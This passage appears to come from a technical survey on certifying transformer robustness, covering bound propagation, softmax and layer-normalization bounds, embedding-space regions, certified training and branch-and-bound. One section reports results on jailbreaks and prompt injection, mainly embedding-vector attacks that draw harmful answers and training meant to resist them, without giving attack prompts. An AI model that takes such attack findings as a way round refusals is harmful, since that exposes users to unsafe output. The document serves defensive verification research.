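Attention mixes positions, so a backward substitution that starts at one position soon has terms for all of them. For n positions and m sequential operations, Shi and colleagues count on the order of m²n² coefficient matrices in a fully backward analysis.

They reduced this by changing direction inside attention. Their procedure has three parts:

- Within an attention layer, the verifier works forward. It writes the bounds on each query, key, score, weight and output directly as linear functions of the input embeddings that can vary. If only one or two words can change, these functions are short.
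- Within the MLP and other steps that treat positions separately, it works backward, as CROWN does.
- When a backward substitution reaches the most recent attention layer, it inserts that layer's stored functions of the input and finishes there, skipping everything earlier.

This takes on the order of m²n matrices. On small models trained on Yelp reviews, a fully backward analysis took 140 seconds and proved an average radius of 0.947. The mixed scheme took 26 seconds and proved an average radius of 0.946. A fully forward analysis took 12 seconds but proved one of only 0.599, because working forward allows fewer terms to cancel.

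Shi and colleagues tested the full method on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. They let one word's embedding move up to a given distance in any direction, and looked for the largest distance at which they could prove that the label stayed the same. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest replacement word that changed the label. The table gives averages over ten correctly classified Yelp reviews.

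| Layers | Radius proved with intervals | Radius proved by Shi and colleagues | Distance to nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Interval bounds weaken by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer, which makes them useless for ordinary transformers. The linear method is far better, but its bound also shrinks quickly, from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word at one layer to 7% at three. On shorter texts from film reviews, the three-layer figure was 29%. The bound may fall short partly because the label could change at a point in the embedding space that is closer than any actual word. But the distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes with depth, so most of the decline probably comes from the relaxation. Shi and colleagues did not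 try BERT, a widely used model from 2018, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

Bonaert and colleagues went back to working forward throughout, but with zonotopes, so a query and a key that depend on the same token contain the same unknowns. Multiplying them gives a constant, some linear terms, and products of unknowns that the verifier has to replace with something simpler. In the earlier example, x is a single unknown e between −1 and 1. The product is e², which lies in [0, 1], so the verifier can avoid the false lower limit of −3. The sum-to-one constraint becomes a linear equation that the verifier can use to eliminate one unknown.

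Ordinary zonotopes let each unknown vary independently, which suits a box but not a ball. "Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers" introduces the multi-norm zonotope, which can also limit the combined size of a group of unknowns. The paper reports average certified radii 28 times as large as the best earlier method's. It also certifies classifiers on long texts in which any word could change to any of its synonyms, where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

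### Choosing better planes

The two planes that Shi and colleagues use for a product both touch the surface along the edge where x is at its minimum. Starting from the opposite edge gives an equally valid pair, and the new lower bound is

xy ≥ dx + by − bd.

In the example with x = y in [−1, 1], this plane is 2x − 1. It also falls to −3, but it does so at x = −1, where the original plane equals 1. The larger of the two planes is never below −1. But using both everywhere isn't practical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially as the verifier passes them through later operations.

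Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to use the ReLU methods from the last section on this problem. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, the larger of them equals

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, which has slope α, gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂, a single plane that blends the two. Setting α to 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues. In the example, setting α to 1/2 cancels the x terms and gives a constant lower bound of −1, compared with −3 for either plane alone. The true minimum is 0, so blending removes two thirds of the error.

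Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing α. The faster one sets each α to 0 or 1 using the same area rule that CROWN and DeepPoly use for ReLU slopes. The slower one adjusts all the α values together to raise the final bound, as alpha-CROWN does. They compared both with Shi's method on sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. In each of the 1,400 verification tasks, one word's embedding could vary.

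With one layer, the new planes brought little or no gain. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 1.8 times the baseline's with the quick version and up to 3.6 times with the slow one. For TinyBERT, the best improvement was about 2.7 times. These are the largest gains on individual tasks, and typical gains were smaller. The slow version proved a smaller radius than the baseline on only one task, but it increased the average time for the six-layer film-review model from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

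Better planes and better softmax bounds reduce separate errors, so a verifier can use both. Liu and colleagues tested this on a three-layer model with the radius fixed, measuring how much each method raised the proven margin between the right and wrong labels. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues raised it by 1.18% on average, the optimized planes by 0.46%, and the combination by 1.61%. At least in that test, neither the planes nor the softmax bounds were the main source of looseness.

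*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also makes the bounds on a product adjustable. One of its two methods interpolates between existing linear bounds, much as Liu and colleagues do. The other encloses the product between two quadratic functions, then takes tangents to them at adjustable points. A quadratic can help in the x = y example because the product there is x², and its tangent at x = 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, which no blend of the two planes can reach.

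### Solving the softmax step exactly

All the softmax bounds so far approximate the weights first and combine them with the values afterward. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, reverse the order. At the point where a verifier reaches the softmax, it usually has an interval for each of the K scores and a fixed number vⱼ for each position, which says how much that position's weight adds to the quantity in the claim. The intervals together form a box. For a lower bound, the verifier needs the smallest value over the box of

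(v₁y₁ + … + v_K y_K)/(y₁ + … + y_K), where yⱼ = exp(sⱼ).

This is a weighted average of the v's, and its exact minimum turns out to be easy to find. The argument has two steps.

With every score but one held fixed, the expression has the form (vy + A)/(y + D), where A and D are constants and D is positive. Its derivative is (vD − A)/(y + D)², whose sign doesn't depend on y. The average therefore rises, falls or stays constant across the whole interval, so moving that score to one of the interval's ends never raises the average. Doing this for each score in turn leads to a corner of the box, but there are 2ᴷ corners, too many to check for a long prompt.

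The second step cuts that number to K + 1. Raising a position's score gives its v more weight, which pulls the average toward that v. The average is therefore smallest when every position with v below the average has its highest score and every position with v above it has its lowest. If the positions are sorted by increasing v, the best corner must have the first m scores at their maximum and the rest at their minimum, for some m from 0 to K. The verifier computes the average for each m and keeps the smallest. With running totals, sorting takes almost all the time, so the total time grows roughly in proportion to K log K.

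For example, let the v's be −1, 0 and 3, and let each exponentiated score lie between 1 and 2.

| m | Exponentiated scores | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 |

The exact minimum is 0.20. Bounding each weight separately puts it between 0.2 and 0.5 and gives a lower bound of 0.10. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't improve that bound, because weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 meet the requirement and still give 0.10. But no scores in the box produce those weights, because the first weight is 2.5 times the third and the largest possible ratio is 2.

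No sound method that uses only the v's and the score intervals can give a tighter bound. That information allows every point in the box, including the one where the minimum occurs, so any higher bound would be false there. A tighter bound needs further information, such as how the scores move together. For instance, if two scores are always equal, both weights are always 0.5, but a box of [−1, 1] for each score allows weights from 0.12 to 0.88.

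The values usually vary as well. To get fixed numbers, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi replace each position's contribution with its lower limit. This is sound because weights are never negative, but it ignores any connection between a position's score and its value. They also minimize separately for each attending position, although there may be no single input that is the worst case for all of them. In one small diagnostic example with a single attending position, the limits on the values accounted for about three quarters of the remaining error.

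### How much does the exact solution help?

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi combined their solver with CROWN and tested the combination on images and synthetic data, not on text. The image models cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. In the simplest test, a model with 16 tokens distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and every pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the combined method certified 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the combined method raised the rate from 46.5% to 92.5%.

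Certified rates were much lower on harder tasks. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, the certified rate at radius 0.03 rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. The test on pictures of clothing used a complete block with attention, a residual connection and an MLP. Taking the better of the CROWN bound and the new bound for each claim raised the share of images both classified correctly and certified at radius 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%. The model classified 70.8% of images correctly before any change to the pixels, so the verifier still failed to certify most of those.

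On some small attention models, the method also certified more trials than slower competitors. In one set of 24 trials, it certified 50.0% and took 0.04 seconds per trial. Alpha-CROWN certified 25.0% and averaged 1.8 seconds, while a verifier that could spend ten minutes per trial splitting the problem into cases certified 29.2% and averaged 6.6 minutes. On a model with several heads and a residual connection, alpha-CROWN did better at radius 0.03, certifying 41.0% against 33.7%, but fell behind at 0.05. The speed advantage disappears for complete blocks, because computing the limits that go into the solver takes far longer than running the solver. On digit images, the combined method took about ten times as long as CROWN.

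The synthetic tests varied the number of tokens from 4 to 128 at a radius of 0.02. The certified rate fell from 18.0% with 4 tokens to 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and zero with 32 or more. With the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues, the rate had already reached zero at 16 tokens.

The bound loosened only slightly with length. The average gap between the proven bound and the worst case that an attack found grew from 0.46 to 0.54. Over the same range, the average margin left after the attack shrank from about 0.25 to 0.01, so many of the longer cases had almost no room for error. The 49-token digit model was also easier to certify than the 16-token one, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to certify. Still, a gap of about 0.5 is far too large when the real margin is a few hundredths, and an exact softmax step did not close it.

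### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale and shift. The subtraction is linear, but the division requires the verifier to bound squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product.

Most of the difficulty in bounding layer normalization comes from the squares used to compute the standard deviation. If a coordinate's difference from the mean could be positive or negative, the best linear lower bound on its square that never goes negative is zero. When this happens for every coordinate, the verifier can't rule out a standard deviation of almost zero, even if no actual input comes close. Models add a small constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. With a common choice of 10⁻⁵, the verifier has to allow for the division enlarging every coordinate,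 and every error in it, about 316 times.

Shi and colleagues trained models with and without the division in layer normalization. For a one-layer Yelp classifier with the division, the average radius they could prove was about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. Removing the division raised this to 48% and lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.5%.

They therefore left the division out of the models in their main tests, and Liu and colleagues did the same six years later. The image models of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi have no layer normalization. Leaving out the division is a reasonable way to make a proof possible for a small classifier trained from scratch. But removing it from a large language model that was trained with it changes what the model computes, so a bound on the simplified network would not apply to the original. The developers would have to train a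 new model without the division or find a way to bound the division much more tightly.

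## What is lost when tokens are replaced by regions of embedding space?

Bound propagation works on continuous regions of input vectors, but a free slot in a prompt template can hold only token embeddings, at most 100,000 of them for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. To apply a continuous method to the template, a verifier has to enclose the slot's allowed embeddings in a region and bound the model over all of it, including vectors that no token produces.

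Replacing tokens with a region that contains them is sound, because a bound that holds everywhere in the region also holds at the tokens. However, a vector in the region that exceeds the threshold refutes only the claim about the region, and every actual prompt may still be below the threshold. Even a complete verifier for regions is therefore incomplete for prompts, unless it also splits the slot's tokens into smaller and smaller groups. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap.

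Working with the tokens directly avoids the mismatch but can require an enormous search. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that always picks its most likely next token. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prefix of limited length makes this transformer give a chosen answer to a single question. An algorithm that solved every such case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to many other problems that researchers have long believed intractable. Enclosing the tokens in a region avoids this search but gives a looser bound.

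### Ball, box and hull

Suppose a slot allows three tokens, with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we want to bound g = xy, the product of the two coordinates. Attention scores contain products like this. Since g is 0 at all three tokens, its true maximum is 0.

A verifier could enclose the tokens in several ways:

- A ball contains every vector within a fixed distance of one embedding. A ball around (0, 0) needs a radius of 1 to reach the other two tokens.
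- An interval box gives each coordinate its own range. The smallest one here is the unit square.
- The convex hull contains every weighted average of the tokens and is the smallest convex region that includes them all. Here it is the triangle with the tokens at its corners.

| Region | Largest value of xy | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The three tokens | 0 | At every token |
| Convex hull | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5) |
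| Ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Box | 1 | (1, 1) |

These are exact maxima, so a more precise analysis of the network cannot lower them. If the threshold is 0.2, the claim is true for the prompts and false for all three regions.

The box does worst because it combines the largest x from one token with the largest y from another. The problem gets worse with more coordinates. Suppose embeddings have 1,000 coordinates and each token has a 1 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the coordinates is 1 at every token and throughout the hull, but it reaches 1,000 in the box.

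A box also depends on the choice of axes. In the two-coordinate example, a box turned 45 degrees, with one side along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), lowers the maximum of xy from 1 to 0.25. It has the same area as the square but leaves out the corner at (1, 1). Casadio and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason. They consider exact convex hulls infeasible to compute in many dimensions, which is true if the verifier needs a description of the hull's faces. But the verifier can maximize a linear function over the hull by evaluating the function at each token and taking the largest result.

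### When the hull costs nothing

A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of some points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every vector in the hull is a weighted average of tokens, so a convex g can't be larger there than at the token where g is largest. The hull therefore gives the exact maximum over the tokens. For example, the maximum of x² + y² is 1 over both the three tokens and the hull, but 2 over the box.

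The product xy is not convex. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 0.25, although it is 0 at both ends.

The argument extends to several slots. If g is convex in each slot's embedding when the others are held fixed, a verifier can start from any point in the hulls and move one slot at a time to a token without lowering g, so the maximum occurs at an actual prompt. The product of a coordinate from one slot and a coordinate from another meets this condition because it is linear in each.

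Transformers don't generally meet this convexity condition. The product of a position's own query and key can behave like xy, which is not convex. An attention weight is an S-shaped function of its own score, convex in the lower half of its range and concave in the upper half. In the MLPs, a ReLU is convex, but its negative is not. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|. With two tokens at x = −1 and x = 1, it outputs 0 for both tokens but 1 at the midpoint. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a language model from having peaks like this between its tokens.

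Linear methods such as CROWN have this problem even if they check only real tokens at the end. A linear function has the same maximum over a set of tokens as over their hull, so the limits l and u that the verifier computes for the first layer hold throughout the hull. The lines it draws from those limits also hold there, as do the limits for each later layer, so its final upper bound on the claim covers every vector in the hull. In the example with xy, no such method can prove a bound below 0.25. The usual planes for a product give xy ≤ x and xy ≤ y on the unit square, and averaging them gives xy ≤ (x + y)/2, which proves a bound of 0.5 at the three tokens.

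### Several free slots

With several slots, these errors can add up. Let each of 20 slots allow the same three tokens, and let g be the sum of xy over the slots. The true maximum is still 0, but the hulls give a bound of 20 × 0.25 = 5 and the boxes give 20.

Later layers can magnify the difference. If a model used this sum as an attention score, the softmax would exponentiate it. The result is 1 for every real prompt, but the hulls allow values up to about 148 and the boxes up to about 485 million. The gap may be smaller in real models, because attention averages over positions and may give each slot less influence when there are more of them. If g were the average of the 20 products instead of their sum, the hulls would still allow 0.25, although the true value is 0.

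### Training a model to fit its boxes

In 2019, two groups proved bounds over large sets of word or character substitutions for small classifiers they had trained to make the bounds tight. Jia and colleagues put a box around the embeddings of each word's permitted replacements and used interval propagation to bound the classifier's output.

Their film-review classifiers were a convolutional network, an LSTM and a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors. In a second task, models judged whether a second sentence follows from a first, and only the second could change. During training, they minimized a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. They started with boxes shrunk toward the original words and gradually enlarged them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified rate by 5 percentage points.

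Training also changed the shape of the boxes. The model passed each word's standard vector through a trained linear layer and a ReLU before the verifier computed the box, which let it learn coordinates in which the box fitted the hull more closely. The convolutional network's certified rate was 74.2% on test reviews with this transformation, and never exceeded 52.2% on development data without it.

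The same idea applies to any step that handles each position separately. A verifier can run such a step on every allowed token and enclose only the results. In many transformers, this would cover the first layer normalization and the first queries, keys and values, and would take 100,000 short computations per slot. The verifier needs the enclosure once attention mixes the slots.

The interval method certified only 0.1% of reviews for a convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. Most of the uncertified reviews were real failures, since a search for substitutions that cause errors left the network correct on just 7.9% of reviews. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised that figure to 35.2%, but the certified rate was still only 0.3%. For the network trained with the bounds, the two rates were nearly equal, at 75.0% under the search and 74.2%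 certified.

Giving synonyms identical embeddings would remove the gap, because each box would shrink to a point. But Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighboring words would merge 19,122 of their 50,000 vocabulary words into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Limiting how many words can change

Many prompt sets allow only a few changes to a given text. Separate boxes or hulls for each position don't capture that limit, because they let every position change at once. Huang and colleagues built a region that accounts for it.

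They started with the convex hull of the original sentence and every sentence that differs from it by one substitution. To allow up to δ substitutions, they stretched this hull away from the original by a factor of δ. The stretched hull contains every allowed sentence. If the original is x₀ and three substitutions at different positions add d₁, d₂ and d₃ to it, then

x₀ + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = the average of x₀ + 3d₁, x₀ + 3d₂ and x₀ + 3d₃.

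Each point on the right is a corner of the hull stretched by a factor of 3, so their average lies inside the stretched hull. The number of corners depends only on the number of single substitutions, not the number of ways to combine them.

The corners of the stretched hull, however, lie far from any real token. In the 20-slot example, suppose that every slot starts at (0, 0) and at most three can change. The allowed set has 9,921 prompts, and the stretched hull has 41 corners. A single slot can reach (3, 0) or (0, 3) in the hull, so the product xy in that slot can be as high as 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, at the midpoint between those two points.

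| Region for 20 slots with at most three changes | Largest sum of xy |
|---|---|
| The allowed prompts | 0 |
| Exact convex hull of the allowed prompts | 0.75 |
| Hull of single changes, stretched by 3 | 2.25 |
| Separate hull for each slot, no limit on changes | 5 |
| Separate box for each slot, no limit on changes | 20 |

Stretching helps here because there are many slots and few changes. With only five slots, the separate hulls would give 1.25 and the stretched hull would still give 2.25.

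Huang and colleagues passed every corner through the first layer, recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values, and passed the resulting intervals through the remaining layers. They trained shallow convolutional classifiers to keep these bounds tight. The table lists their results alongside those of Jia and colleagues.

| Study | Task and permitted changes | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training for proofs | Correct under every permitted change |
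|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Film reviews, synonyms for every word | 89% | 81% | At least 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | Sentence pairs, synonyms for every word in the second sentence | 83% | 79% | At least 72.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Film-review sentences, up to three synonyms | 84.8% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Film-review sentences, up to three typos | 79.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
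| Huang and colleagues | News articles, up to two typos | 89.5% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

The last column comes from proofs in the first study and exhaustive checks in the second, where the interval proofs gave similar results. The models lost between 2 and 8 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. That loss may be acceptable for a small classifier, but these figures don't show how much accuracy a large language model would lose with similar training.

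Huang and colleagues also improved certification by replacing standard word vectors with ones that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. With ordinary training and one permitted change, the interval method could certify up to 33.2% more sentences, but accuracy fell slightly. This method can't help prove a claim about harmful outputs over arbitrary tokens, because a free slot includes tokens with unrelated and opposite meanings.

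Xu and colleagues later enforced the limit of δ changed words without stretching anything. Because each word has its own term in their linear bound, dynamic programming can find the largest total for each number of changes among the first word, the first two words and so on. This gives the same result as adding the δ largest gains to the original sentence's total. If the possible gains are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and two words may change, the bound rises by 0.8 rather than by 1.1, the sum of all four.

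Training the film-review transformer to keep such bounds tight lowered its accuracy from 82.0% to 78.5%, on average over several runs. But the verifier then proved it correct on 77.4% of sentences when up to six words could change.

### What a small ball covers

Many certificates for transformers cover a small ball around one prompt's embeddings. Such a ball is easy to describe without listing tokens, but it may contain no prompt except the original.

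*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of attention patterns, such as which token a head attends to most, that hold when every coordinate of every token's embedding can change by up to a fixed radius, in most tests 0.001 or 0.002. The paper also measures the distances between all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, taking distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The closest pair of tokens was 0.030 apart, so these radii are 3% to 7% of the smallest possible token swap. The median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor was 0.106, more than 50 times the larger radius.

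The certified ball therefore contains exactly one prompt of that length. A single forward pass would give the exact value for that prompt, so the result adds nothing as a threshold claim over prompts. Zhang and colleagues say clearly that they target small continuous disturbances, not word substitutions. Their certificates can still show whether an observed attention pattern depends on tiny details of the input vectors, which matters for interpreting the model.

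Enlarging the ball until it includes other tokens makes the proof harder. In experiments on classifiers that represent a whole sentence by one vector, Casadio and colleagues found that smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences with the same meaning. Boxes drawn around both a sentence and generated variations of it were easier to verify than the balls and contained more of these unseen sentences. Comparing volumes showed that the improvement came partly from the boxes' size and partly from their shape.

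A larger region can also include sentences with a different meaning. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a chatbot must recognize when a user asks whether it is human. They asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If a verified region contained both, the proof would guarantee that the chatbot's classifier gets the second one wrong. This matters less for a cap on harm, which should hold whatever the prompt means.

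Zhang and colleagues also tried a region built from five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. At each position t, they averaged the five embeddings to get a center cₜ, and allowed the vectors

cₜ + α₁(x₁ₜ − cₜ) + … + α₅(x₅ₜ − cₜ), with each α between −1 and 1,

where xᵢₜ is paraphrase i's embedding at position t. Setting one α to 1 and the rest to 0 gives one complete paraphrase, and the region also contains every weighted average of the five. It was up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ball, and it revealed a difference between two attention heads that had looked equally stable inside the ball.

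The region covers far fewer prompts than its width suggests. The five α's are the same at every position, so the region generally doesn't include a prompt that takes its first word from one paraphrase and its second from another. The only prompts it is certain to contain are the five paraphrases, and five forward passes would settle a threshold claim about those. A separate hull for each of ten positions, with five choices at each, would cover almost ten million prompts. Its bound would probably be looser, but testing those prompts individually would take a forward pass for each.

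### Can vectors cause harm that prompts can't?

How much the extra vectors matter depends on whether a language model behaves worse on them than on the embeddings of actual tokens. Much of the evidence comes from continuous prompts, also called soft prompts, input vectors that researchers optimize without requiring them to match tokens.

Continuous prompts control a model's output more closely than text does. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for inputs that would make a model produce a chosen set of next-token probabilities. With five-token prefixes on a model of about a billion parameters, continuous prompts generally came closer to the target than discrete ones. Replacing more tokens with free vectors improved the match, although even fully continuous prompts failed to reach some targets. Yu and colleagues showed theoretically that, for some sets of questions,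 no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers in response to discrete prompts of polynomial length. Earlier work had shown that continuous prompts can make a suitable transformer reproduce any finite dataset.

These results probably overstate the loss from using a hull, because Wang and colleagues' continuous search could move outside the hull of the token embeddings. Their discrete search was also a heuristic that changed one token at a time, so it may have missed better text.

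Converting a continuous prompt back to text loses most of its effect. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each optimized vector with its nearest token produces gibberish and removes the entire gain in performance. The paper suggests that models may behave erratically on vectors between tokens because they are trained only on token embeddings. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, preserved some of the effect by training a model to describe continuous prompts in ordinary language. The descriptions kept 32% of the original performance on average. Vectors can also change a model's behavior without coming close to another token. In tests for *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), small shifts in the embeddings substantially changed the model's internal representations while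 the nearest token stayed the same.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open models on 300 harmful requests. Optimized embedding vectors often produced harmful answers far more frequently than the plain requests did. Across models, the vectors' success rate had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the success rate of a collection of six text-based attacks. A model that resists these vectors is therefore more likely to resist text-based attacks, but the correlation doesn't show that a particular vector has a text equivalent.

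If the only bad inputs in a region are vectors between token embeddings, a failed proof is a false alarm for a service that accepts only text, because its users can't enter those vectors. Someone who can run the model on their own hardware can feed it any vector, but could usually retrain it too, so a bound on the original weights would offer little protection.

A ball around a harmful request can also miss text that matters. *MixAT* (2025) compares ways of training models to refuse harmful requests. Before this training, at least one text-based attack succeeded on 100% of requests to a 7-billion-parameter model. This fell to about 70% after training only against small continuous changes to the requests, and to 77.5% after training only on paraphrased requests. Adding continuous changes to the paraphrases lowered it to 15%. Training within balls around the original wording evidently didn't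 prepare the model for rewritten requests, which can lie far away in embedding space.

*SecPO* (2026) found no benefit from continuous training against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document are meant to override the user's. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after training on a fixed set of text examples, compared with between 2.2% and 7.0% across six versions of continuous training.

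Theory gives some reason to expect that training a model against changes to its embedding vectors also protects it somewhat against changes to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a bound on the error that an attacker can cause by changing tokens. The bound falls as the radius of the vector changes used in training grows, and it also depends on how strongly the embedding table stretches different directions. The proof covers simplified transformers, without softmax, that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. The result helps explain why this kind of training sometimes works, but it doesn't give a bound for any real language model.

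## Can splitting the problem into cases close the gap?

Relaxations are tighter over small ranges than over large ones, so a verifier that fails to prove a claim can divide the problem into smaller cases and try again. This method, called branch-and-bound, has four steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the quantity in the claim.
2. If the bound is at or below the threshold, report that the claim holds.
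3. Otherwise, run the network at an input where the bound is high. If the output exceeds the threshold, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the problem into cases that together cover it, and return to step 1 for each case.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split the problem. The verifier can divide the input region, or it can treat the two sides of an unstable ReLU's bend as separate cases. The claim holds if the verifier proves it in every case. If time runs out before it does, the highest bound among the unproved cases is still a valid bound for the whole problem.

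### Splitting a ReLU

The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, shows why the second kind of split works. Its true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives 1.5 for any choice of slopes. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through and the network computes x₁. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the ReLU outputs 0 and the network computes x₂. Both x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, so splitting into these two cases gives the exact maximum.

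*Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the network becomes a single affine function once every ReLU has a fixed side. The verifier can then solve that case exactly. However, 20 unstable neurons have about a million combinations of sides, and 100 have about 10³⁰. A verifier usually needs far fewer cases, because it stops splitting wherever it has a proof, and fixing one neuron can tighten the limits on others until they are no longer unstable. Even so, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that the search tree grows exponentially and that verifiers keep it manageable mainly with heuristics.

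The verifier also has to use the condition that defines each case. The earlier network, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], has a true maximum of 1. In the case where x is negative, f(x) = x + 1. Ordinary bound propagation still maximizes this over the original region and gets 2, at x = 1, which is outside the case.

*Beta-CROWN* corrects this by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. Here it adds −βx, where β can be any number from 0 up. Since x is negative in this case, the added term is positive or zero, so the result is still an upper bound:

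f(x) ≤ x + 1 − βx = 1 + (1 − β)x.

Over [−1, 1], this gives 2 with β = 0 and 1 with β = 1. The verifier adds one such multiplier for each split neuron during backward substitution, then adjusts the multipliers and slopes together. A poor choice of multipliers loosens the bound but can't make it invalid.

The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. Suppose one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x < 0. Adding β(x − 0.5) and −βx to the upper bound lowers it by 0.5β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the verifier can push the bound below any threshold and discard the case. Branch-and-bound gives a complete verifier when combined with beta-CROWN, but not with plain CROWN, which can't detect such contradictions.

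Speed matters because the number of cases is so large. *Beta-CROWN* reports a test on 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a one-hour limit for each. An older method that solved a linear program for every case processed an average of 1,021 cases in 39 minutes and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. The Beta-CROWN method, which ran many cases at once on a graphics processor, averaged 208,018 cases in two minutes and ran out of time on 3%. With a simpler rule for choosing which neuron to split, it needed 509,608 cases and almost twice as long.

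Splitting can close most of the gap in small networks. For one digit classifier trained to resist attacks, CROWN alone certified 1.0% of test images, while beta-CROWN with splitting certified 70.5%, taking an average of 21 seconds per image. An attack showed that no sound verifier could certify more than 76.5%. On a classifier of small color photographs, splitting raised the certified rate from 21.5% to 46.5%, and the upper limit was 65.0%.

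### Splitting products and exponentials

A ReLU is straight on both sides of its bend, so one split at the bend makes its linear bounds exact. The products and exponentials in attention are curved everywhere, so splitting reduces the error without removing it. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends splitting to these operations with a method called GenBaB. It can split the range [l, u] of any number that feeds into a nonlinear operation into [l, p] and [p, u], where p is a point in the range.

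Halving the range of one number in a product halves the largest error of a bounding plane. Splitting can also account for a connection between the two numbers that the planes ignore. In the earlier example of xy with x = y in [−1, 1], the true minimum is 0, but a single plane gives a lower bound of −3 and the best blend of two planes gives −1. Splitting at zero makes both numbers positive in one case and negative in the other, and in each case one of the two planes gives a bound of exactly 0. GenBaB can find that plane because it adjusts the blend. Liu and colleagues later adjusted the blend without splitting.

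The middle of a range is often a poor place to split. On [−5, 5], for example, the exponential is nearly flat at the left end and very steep at the right. If the upper line joins the endpoints and the lower line is tangent to the curve at the midpoint, the area between the lines is 732. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 315, and splitting at about 2.8 reduces it to 134. GenBaB computes good split points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table. It treats the softmax as exponentials and a division, and looks up a point for whichever operation it needs to split. The table is built once per model, which took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

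GenBaB also has to select which number to split. Computing a full new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it recomputes only the lines for the operations that use that number, then uses stored linear functions to carry the result directly back to the input. This gives an estimate of how much the split would improve the bound.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on vision transformers that classify small color photographs. Every pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its full range, and the verifier had 300 seconds per image. They removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and those on which an attack succeeded, so the table covers only images of intermediate difficulty.

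| Layers | Heads | Test cases | Proved without splitting | Proved by splitting only ReLUs | Proved by GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

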